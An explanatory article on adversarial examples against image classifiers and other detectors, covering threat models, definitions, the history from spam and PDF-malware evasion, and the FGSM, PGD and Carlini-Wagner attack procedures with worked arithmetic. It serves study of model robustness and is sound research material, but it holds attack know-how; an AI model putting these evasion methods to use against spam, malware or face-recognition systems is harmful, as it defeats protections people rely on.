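# Adversarial examples and adversarial attacks on deep learning systems

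## Neural networks, inputs and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err where a competent judge would not. The best-known kind is a photograph with pixel changes too small for people to notice that cause an image-recognition program to mislabel it, often with high confidence. An adversarial attack is the procedure that finds such an input. Attackers can also target spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers. Weak players have used a trick that seems related to beat Go programs that no human professional can match, but whether it counts as an adversarial attack depends on the definition.

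The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and the problem is still open. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that current systems "remain vulnerable to attacks that can cause spectacular failures".

### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. For a picture, the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers and returns ten scores, one per digit.

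A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The results become the input of the next layer. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Even a small digit-recognition network, with two layers of 100 units between the pixels and the ten outputs, has nearly 90,000 weights.

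Four pixels are enough to follow the arithmetic. Take an invented task: a picture has two pixels in its top row and two in its bottom row, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the classifier must decide which row is brighter. Suppose it computes

score = 4 × (top left) + 1 × (top right) − 1 × (bottom left) − 4 × (bottom right)

and answers "top" if the score is positive and "bottom" if it is negative. The picture (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) gets a score of 1.0, so the answer is "top", which is right.

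The weights are lopsided, but this might never show up on ordinary data. If both pixels of a row always have the same brightness in the available pictures, the score is five times the difference in brightness between the rows, and the classifier is always right. Evenly spread weights (2.5, 2.5, −2.5, −2.5) would produce identical scores on all those pictures, so nothing in the data favours these more sensible weights over the lopsided ones.

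The loss measures how wrong an answer is. The usual method converts the scores into probabilities and computes −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. In the example, a standard conversion turns the score of 1.0 into a probability of 0.73 for "top", so the loss is 0.31.

Training software works out how the loss on labelled examples would change if each weight changed a little, shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same calculation to work out how the loss would change if each pixel's value changed a little. In the study of attacks, "gradient" means the resulting list of slopes, one per input value. For the four-pixel picture, the gradient is about (−1.08, −0.27, 0.27, 1.08), so darkening the top left pixel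 or brightening the bottom right one raises the loss fastest.

Changing those two pixels by 0.15 each turns the picture into (0.45, 0.6, 0.4, 0.55). Its top row is still brighter, with a total of 1.05 against 0.95, but the score has fallen to −0.2 and the answer is "bottom". The changed picture is a simple adversarial example, and the added change, (−0.15, 0, 0, +0.15), is the perturbation. Real networks transform their inputs in far more complicated, nonlinear ways, so the slopes differ from picture to picture, and practical attacks have to recompute them as they go.

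### The threat model

Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker one assumes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe the usual way to specify that attacker, a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They call for one even from researchers with no interest in security, because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

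An attacker may want to cause any error or one specific error. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack on a classifier C succeeds if C(x_adv) ≠ y, where x_adv is the altered input and y is the true label, while a targeted attack succeeds if C(x_adv) = y*, a label the attacker chose in advance. The two goals are equivalent when there are only two labels, but with a thousand, it is much easier to get a school bus classified as anything else than as an ostrich. Sometimes only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to classify a malicious file as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake.

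Knowledge comes in degrees:

- A white-box attacker has the weights. In the four-pixel case this person reads off 4, 1, −1, −4 and knows at once which pixels to touch.
- A grey-box attacker can run the network on any input but cannot see the weights. Here a few trial pictures and their scores would reveal them anyway.
- A black-box attacker sees only the answers of the finished system, "top" or "bottom", and has to feel for the place where the answer flips.

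Terms for how much an attacker knows vary a lot between papers, so it helps to check how each paper uses them. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the type of classifier and the input features but not the weights or the training data. Carlini's group uses "black-box" for every kind of query access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists a fourth degree, "no-box", for an attacker with no knowledge and no direct access. Attackers rarely know nothing, however. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

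Most research on defences assumes a white-box attacker. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that designers should expect the enemy to learn how a system works and should keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key. A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with less, but the reverse is not always true.

The last part of a threat model says what the attacker may change. Without some limit the problem is empty, since an attacker could simply swap the picture for another one. The common rule sets a budget, written ε (epsilon), on the size of the perturbation, and a norm is a way of measuring that size. Two norms dominate work on images:

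- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add the squares, take the root.

The perturbation (−0.15, 0, 0, +0.15) has an L-infinity norm of 0.15 and an L2 norm of √(0.0225 + 0.0225), about 0.21. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 and brightening a single pixel by 0.2 both give an L2 norm of 0.2, but their L-infinity norms are 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. An L-infinity budget favours faint changes across all the pixels, while an L2 budget also allows a strong change in a few pixels.

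A claim of robustness is meaningful only relative to such a budget. In the example, the absolute values of the weights add up to 10, so changing each pixel by at most ε lowers the score by at most 10ε. No perturbation with an L-infinity norm under 0.1 can flip this picture's classification. At 0.15 an attacker can flip it, as shown, but the same budget also allows (0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55), where the bottom row really is brighter and "bottom" is correct. The norm is therefore an imperfect proxy for whether the right answer has stayed the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that threat models of this kind are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well. They defend them as a well-defined exercise because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. Researchers disagree about how much, if at all, the definition should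 depend on small changes.

Attacks on a finished model are called evasion. Vassilev and colleagues list them separately from poisoning, in which an attacker who can reach the training data plants examples so that the model learns something false. One kind of poisoning installs a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular mark appears. For example, the model might classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the mark is on it. This report covers evasion, so the model's weights stay fixed after training and the attacker controls only the input.

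### From spam filters to invisible changes

The field began with work on spam, before deep networks drew general attention to it in 2014. Many papers date the field to 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of work, finds that the misconception is still widespread.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. They used a standard filter that weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the weights. On a collection with 481 spam messages, it missed 94. The simulated spammer then added up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message, and the filter missed all 481. A second filter, which took the spammer's best strategy into account, missed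 93. This result rests on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and the spammer knows the filter completely. When the game went on for many rounds, the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Words that had helped disguise spam became suspicious, the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again.

Such a filter is linear, like the four-pixel classifier, because every word changes the score by a fixed amount. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. They credited the nonlinearity, but they had in effect designed their attack for linear classifiers.

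Both men also co-wrote the paper that overturned the idea. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; online copy 2017) used the gradient to decide which features to change, a method that works for any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input. The attack was first used to get a "3" classified as a "7", although the altered image barely resembled a "7". It was then tested on PDF malware, where the attacker could only add keywords because removing content tends to break the file. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, but only because their gradients were close to zero in many places and gave the search no direction. The search made progress again once the attack also pulled each file towards known harmless ones. Attackers without access to the detector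 did nearly as well by training a substitute on just 100 files and attacking that.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached the same result while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would turn one label into another. According to Biggio and Roli, the group expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. Formally, for an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel kept in the permitted range. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a varied set of pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which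 is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random noise is far less effective than these perturbations. When the group covered digits in so much noise that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Perturbations found by the group's search reduced accuracy to zero at roughly a sixteenth of that size.

They also reported transfer, in which an attack made against one model succeeds on another. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Altered images that all fooled one network also fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half in 26.2% of cases, and a network trained on the other half in 5.9%. The 5.9% is modest, since noise of the same size produced 2.4% errors, but these were the smallest perturbations that worked on the original network. When they enlarged the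 perturbations by more than half, the error on the network from the other half rose to 43%, against 2.7% for equally strong noise, so the weakness could not be just an accident of one training run.

This was hard to reconcile with test accuracy, the standard check of such systems, which measures the share of correct answers on images held back from training. The digit networks did very well on it, with under 2% errors. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network can classify new photographs correctly and still misclassify a nearly identical copy of a photograph it gets right, which most researchers had assumed would not happen. They asked how a network that generalises so well could be confused by images indistinguishable from ordinary ones. They suggested that such inputs might be extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every image, but said they had no deep understanding of the matter.

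Part of the answer is that test accuracy is an average over inputs that turn up by chance, while an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. The four-pixel classifier would score 100% on any test set with even rows. More random testing hardly helps. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

The weakness also does not depend on flaws in the training data. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, in image-processing networks with random weights and under certain conditions on depth and layer width, a single step along the gradient flips the answer with a probability of at least 95%. The step is spread over the entire image, and its total L2 norm is on the order of one typical pixel value. The theorem covers untrained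 networks, whose answers are arbitrary, so it does not establish whether training makes the weakness better or worse.

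## What counts as an adversarial example

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in a narrow and a broad sense, and they do not always state which one they mean. The barely visible perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found qualify in both senses. The two senses differ in whether they include images that depict nothing, unaltered photographs, and small alterations that change the correct answer.

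### Two definitions

In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small, harmful change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations to examples from the dataset". Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a formal version. Let f be the classifier and x an ordinary input that it labels correctly. An altered input x* is an adversarial example within the budget ε if

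- f(x*) ≠ f(x), so the model's answer changes;
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the perturbation, measured in the chosen norm, stays within the budget;
- O(x*) = O(x), so the right answer stays the same.

O is an "oracle", a judge who gives every input its true label, or "garbage" if it has none. Researchers normally assume the third condition holds. They pick a small ε and treat every point within ε of a labelled photograph as having the same label, so a computer can score any number of attacks without further human labelling.

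The broad sense does not require a starting input or a measure of distance from it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make ...". In symbols, the condition is f(x*) ≠ O(x*), where x* comes from an attacker. The source of the input matters under this definition, but the input itself need not be special in any way.

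Gilmer and colleagues argue for the broad definition by looking at what real attackers need. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter has to keep the fight watchable but can crop the picture as much as viewers will tolerate. A spammer can write any message that still carries the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face-recognition camera. In 2018 they looked for a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change and could not find a convincing one. They also tested a digit classifier that had so far withstood attacks within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. They drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error. People can still read such a digit, so it counts as an adversarial example under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one, because the change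 far exceeds the budget.

Both definitions depend on a judge. In the narrow sense, the judge labels x, and someone has to confirm that x* keeps that label. In the broad sense, the judge has to label every input an attacker might think of, and Tramèr and colleagues say this is why most research fell back on the narrow definition. According to Gilmer's group, which included Goodfellow, Goodfellow and colleagues had meant small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score. They had hoped that solutions would carry over to harder settings, but by 2018 that had not happened.

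### Pictures of nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images that people see as static or abstract patterns but networks label with near certainty. Their evolutionary algorithm altered an image at random, ran it through the network and kept it if its confidence score for any class was higher than the previous best for that class. In fewer than 50 rounds, it produced static that a digit-recognition network with an error rate below 1% labelled as a digit with 99.99% confidence.

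AlexNet, which sorts images into a thousand classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds of pixel-by-pixel changes, the median confidence across the classes was about 22%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. A second method, which produced regular patterns instead of static, raised the median to 88% in 5,000 rounds, about as high as for natural photographs.

The group then retrained both networks with an extra class for fooling images. This cut AlexNet's median confidence on newly bred patterns from 88% to 12%, but the digit network was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining as before. *SPOOF* (2025) repeated the original experiments on modern networks and found that fooling images still work and that retraining gives only partial protection. The most susceptible network was ViT-B/16, a transformer.

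The narrow definition excludes fooling images because they have no ordinary starting image from which to measure a distance. The broad definition includes them, but it also counts a standard classifier as wrong on every meaningless picture, even random static that nobody designed, because the judge's answer is "garbage" and the classifier has no such label. It makes more sense to look for the mistake in the classifier's confidence or in what the larger system does with its answer, such as a door lock accepting static as its owner's face.

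The images may also have some meaning to people. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many contained features of their class, such as the red stitching on a white background in the "baseball" image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could reliably anticipate the machine's label, even for images that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that agreement between people and the machine was weak and varied a lot across participants and images. Some of it seemed to come from educated guesses, such as matching a colour to one of the few available labels. When they controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell to near chance.

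The reply is more convincing, because people can guess which label a machine will give a pattern without seeing the object in it. People who are forced to choose a label also can't report that they see nothing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) therefore adds a "Cannot tell" button, a practical version of the judge's "garbage" verdict, next to the ten class labels so that lucky guesses are not counted as recognition.

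### Photographs that nobody altered

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 unmodified photographs that image classifiers get wrong. The collection, ImageNet-A, covers 200 classes from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The group downloaded pictures from nature and photo-sharing sites and ran them through two ResNet-50 classifiers. They deleted every picture that either network classified correctly in any of ten crops, or for which either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and selected clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter and 80 made the final set.

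DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers get 90% or more on usual photographs of the same classes, and the group estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%. Because the images were chosen for their difficulty, the 2% figure is not a good guide to how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The result does show that networks share weaknesses. For example, they often wrongly detected a shovel in images with snow. Researchers still use the collection, and *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) includes it in tests of models that handle both images and text.

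These photographs don't meet the narrow definition, because there is no perturbation and no correctly classified original. Whether they meet the broad one depends on what "designed" means. Gilmer and colleagues count selection as a form of attack. In their "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model misclassifies one. On this reading, a misclassified dragonfly photograph is an adversarial example if someone submitted it to cause an error, but the error is an ordinary mistake if a hiker uploaded the photograph without that intent.

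Most of Gilmer's group also concluded that a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes a system easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed in the same paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and use them against other models. His criteria measure how dangerous an attack is, not whether its inputs count as adversarial examples. Photographs from ImageNet-A also fool other models, but finding them took months of work, whereas an attacker can use a gradient to find a harmful change to almost any picture.

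### Changes that alter the right answer

The narrow definition can also fail for perturbations within the budget. In the four-pixel example, a budget of 0.15 was large enough to make the bottom row brighter, so the classifier is right to switch its answer to "bottom". A test that checks only the first two conditions would still record this as a successful attack. More seriously, it would count a classifier as robust for wrongly continuing to answer "top".

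Tramèr and colleagues built such cases from MNIST digits. For each digit, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, shifted and rotated it to line up, and copied over as few of the differences as possible. In one case, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, 37% of the program's changes and 88% of the hand edits succeeded.

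They tested these digits on a model with a mathematical guarantee. Its certified accuracy at a budget of 0.4 was 87%, meaning that for 87% of test images, a proof shows that no change within the budget can alter the model's correct answer. On the program's 100 digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the guarantee, but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, agreement fell to 12%. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the model's answer stays the same even when a change within the budget makes a different answer correct.

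Defended models did worse on this test than an undefended one. On digits that people labelled differently after a change within this budget, the undefended model agreed with people 51% of the time, while five defended models did so 8% to 27% of the time. However, three of those five defences were not claimed to work against changes of this kind.

These digits are adversarial examples under the broad definition, because someone designed them and the model's answer is wrong, but not under the narrow one, because the model's answer has not changed. A better norm cannot fully remove this disagreement. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always respects the judge's labels is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a distance, every input would be closer to examples of its own class than to those of any other class, so copying the label of its nearest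 neighbour would classify it correctly.

### Whether people are immune

If people err on the same inputs, their judgment is a poor standard of correctness. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do, using 38 volunteers. They perturbed photographs so that ten networks at once would confuse a cat with a dog, a spider with a snake, or broccoli with cabbage. Each network had an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbations had an L-infinity norm of 32 on the 255-step brightness scale, large enough to notice. Volunteers saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and pressed one of two buttons.

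Of the 35 people who sorted pictures of cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones. Noise alone could explain that, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations upside down, which barely affected networks. Twenty-two of the 35 people were less accurate with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down ones. In another test, neither of the available answers was correct. Volunteers might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the answer the attack targeted more often than chance in all three groups.

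These pictures generally did not fool people who had time to look. Elsayed and colleagues therefore used the label people gave the clean picture when they had time as the correct answer, and treated people who saw a picture only briefly as the target of the attack. They point out that adversarial examples for people could not exist if the definition required either disagreement with people or an imperceptible change.

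The first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) has the same number of volunteers as the 2018 study, split in the same way, so it probably uses the same data and is not an independent confirmation. Errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. In a version without a time limit, 50 other people still made slightly more errors (13.5% against 8.9%), possibly because such strong perturbations hide part of the picture.

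Three new experiments, each with just under 400 people, used much fainter perturbations, from 2 to 16 brightness steps. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the attack pushed the two versions towards different wrong classes, and people had to say which looked more like one of those classes, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. At 2 steps, they chose the version the attack had pushed towards the class in question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time.

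The effect is reliable but tiny, and it is not an error, since neither omelette is a cat and the question has no right answer. When people had to name what was in a single picture, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. The experiments establish that people respond to some information in the perturbations, but human judgment can still largely serve as the standard for small perturbations.

Later work further complicates the use of human judgement as the standard. Gaziv and colleagues (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained to resist attacks to design small image changes that strongly disrupted how people categorised images, or steered them to a category chosen in advance. *L-WISE* (2024) used similar changes to help people classify photographs of moths and skin lesions more accurately, by enhancing the images towards their true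 class. This raises the question of whether such changes bring out features already in the picture or add features of something that is not there. If they add features, a viewer who sees a new object may just be reporting what the image now contains.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that even standard attacks produce some images that people also label differently from the original. Part of a model's measured failure therefore comes from scoring it against a label that no longer fits the image. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which compared models with ten human judgements on each of 1,008 images, argues that training a model to resist attacks does not ensure that it sorts images as people do.

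People also disagree about what an image shows. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) made nearly 20,000 digit-like images close to the points where networks switch answers, and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people to study how human readings vary. If some people read an image as a 4 and others as a 9, there is no single right answer for an attack to overturn. Just as a definition based on a norm must specify a budget, one based on human judgement must specify how many people judge, how much time they have, what answers they may give and how many must agree.

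What a human study measures also depends on the question participants are asked. *SCOOTER* (2025), a procedure for testing attacks that have no fixed budget, has each participant rate how modified 106 images look and excludes anyone who fails two of six attention checks. These ratings measure whether an image arouses suspicion, but a separate question is needed to establish whether the model's label is wrong.

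### A checklist

The following questions apply to any attack, on images or anything else.

1. Did someone build or select the input in order to make the system fail?
2. Did the attacker stay within what the threat model allows?
3. Who or what decides the right answer, and under what conditions? It could be a panel of unhurried people, a physical measurement or the rules of a game.
4. By that standard, is the system's answer wrong?
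5. Would a competent judge get this input right, and does the system normally do well on the task? If not, the problem may just be too hard, or the system poor.
6. Is there an ordinary starting input that the system handled correctly?
7. Is the change within a stated budget, in a stated norm?
8. Has anyone checked that the right answer is still the same after the change?

An attack that satisfies the first five produces an adversarial example in the broad sense. The narrow sense requires all eight.

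## Computing an attack from the model's gradients

An attacker who has the weights can treat the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem, and there are two ways to set it up. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 attack programs, call them fixed-budget and minimum-norm. A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L as far as the budget allows:

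maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y

In both versions, every pixel must stay within the permitted brightness range. Szegedy and colleagues were solving a minimum-norm problem when they looked for the smallest change that would make a model label a picture "ostrich". A fixed-budget attack is used to measure a model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget.

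For a deep network, neither problem has a solution that one can simply write down. For a linear model, the fixed-budget problem does.

### A linear model with 1,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs. The weights have an average size of 0.1, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η, the sum of each weight times the change to its input. To raise the score the most, the attacker adds 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.01 wherever it is negative. Each input then contributes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 on average, and the 1,000 inputs together raise the score by 1.0, enough to take it from −0.5 to +0.5 and flip the classifier's answer.

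Goodfellow and colleagues give a general rule that the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average weight size and n is the number of inputs. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation is ε however many inputs there are, but the effect grows with their number. The same budget would move the score by only 0.01 with ten inputs, but by 268 with the 268,203 inputs of a 299 × 299 pixel colour image.

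Random noise does much worse. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. The attacker's roughly thirtyfold advantage comes entirely from knowing the signs of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also used this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist, an explanation that is more contested.

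### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but close to a given input its loss behaves almost as if it were. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then for a small perturbation η

L(x + η, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·η

This is the linear problem again, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the best perturbation within an L-infinity budget has the same form:

η = ε × sign(g)

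The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues named, computes the gradient once and uses only its signs. It changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the budget does more damage than the one this method produces. Goodfellow's group trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits. On all ten digits, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 on rescaled pixel values produced an error rate of about 87%.

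The formula uses only the loss, so it includes no check on whether the correct answer has changed. With a budget of 0.15, it turns the four-pixel picture into the version whose bottom row really is brighter, so the classifier's new answer is correct. Whoever runs the attack has to choose a budget small enough to rule out such cases.

The other weakness is the straight-line approximation. If the slopes change within the budget, a single long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. For this reason, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats the method as a minimum test that a model must pass to be robust in any meaningful sense. Passing the test reveals much less about a model's robustness than failing it does.

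### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The fix is to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Carlini and Wagner credit this iterative version to Kurakin and colleagues. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues added random starting points and studied what the search finds. They made the method the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows.

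1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if a pixel has gone further than ε from its original value, put it back to the edge of the budget. Do the same with values outside the permitted brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
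6. Start again from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run causes an error.

As a formula, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel has the original value 0.60, the budget is 0.10 and the step is 0.03. The pixel may lie anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70. If it currently stands at 0.68 and the gradient pushes it up, the step takes it to 0.71 and the projection returns it to 0.70. ("Descent" is a leftover from the usual purpose of the algorithm, which is to make a quantity smaller. Here it climbs the loss.)

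Such a search may not find the highest loss within the budget, because it stops at any point from which every small step lowers the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five example images. The runs ended about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses, but acknowledged that isolated points with far higher loss might exist where gradients do not lead. Five images is a small sample, but the results suggest that a few restarts are enough to get close to the highest loss the method can find.

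Attacks that use more computation still find more errors. Mądry's group trained a digit network on adversarial examples to make it resistant, and then attacked it at a budget of 0.3. Its robust accuracy was 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method and 93.2% after 40 steps of PGD. It fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255, a similarly trained network scored 56.1% under the single-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Both attacks were run on the same network, so the ten-point gap is due only to the single-step attack being weaker.

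In the digit experiments the step size was 0.01, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.4. A pixel that starts at one edge of the budget is 0.6 away from the other edge and can't reach it in 40 steps, which may partly explain why 100 steps did better. Auto-PGD, a later version used in the standard attack collection AutoAttack, adjusts the step size automatically. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), the first step is twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, the program halves the step size if the loss has stopped improving, and continues from the best point so far.

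PGD is still widely used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two image model designs and found that running PGD from three random starts raised its success rate on all four datasets but did not change which design was more vulnerable. A weak PGD setting may therefore be good enough to rank similar models even when it overstates their robustness.

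### The smallest change: the Carlini and Wagner attack

PGD uses all the perturbation it is allowed and does not directly show how small a change would have been enough. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) looked for the smallest change that makes a network give a chosen wrong label t.

The condition "the answer is t" is awkward for gradient methods because it is either true or false, with no slope in between. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a quantity that falls smoothly as the goal comes nearer:

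f(x′) = max( highest score of any label other than t − score of t, −κ )

If "cat" has a score of 5 and the target "dog" has 3, f is 2. With κ set to zero, f reaches zero as soon as "dog" draws level and stays there. The attack then minimises a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ)

The first term, the squared L2 norm, keeps the change small, and the second pushes the model's answer towards the target. Once "dog" is ahead, only the first term is left, and the search shrinks the perturbation until "dog" barely leads. Setting κ to 10 instead makes the search continue until "dog" leads by ten points. The resulting error is more confident and more likely to transfer to other models.

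The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search barely changes the image and the attack fails, while too large a value makes the attack succeed with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest value that works. They also avoid clipping by writing each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w. Saving the result as an image file rounds each pixel to a multiple of 1/255, which can destroy their faintest perturbations, so they include this rounding as the last step of the attack.

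Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar sum, with the ordinary loss in place of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on digits with randomly chosen targets. The one built on the ordinary loss always succeeded but needed changes about 25% larger than the best candidate. Three built on probabilities worked only 44% to 55% of the time. According to Carlini and Wagner, the probability of the target hardly responds to small changes near the original image, so c has to be enormous to start the search. Closer to the target the slopes become steep, and the enormous c outweighs the term that keeps the change small. Raw scores rise much more evenly. The choice of f matters less when the size of the change is fixed in advance. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the new objective on their CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 46.8%, against 45.8% with the ordinary loss.

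Carlini and Wagner's attack never failed on ordinary networks. For ImageNet photographs and a target label chosen at random from the thousand classes, its changes had an average L2 norm of 0.96, spread over 268,203 colour values. Switching one colour value of one pixel from fully off to fully on would give a norm of 1.0. DeepFool, the best earlier L2 method, can cause an error but cannot choose which wrong label the network gives. Its changes were about one and a half times as large on digits and five times as large on CIFAR-10 as those Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to reach the easiest wrong label.

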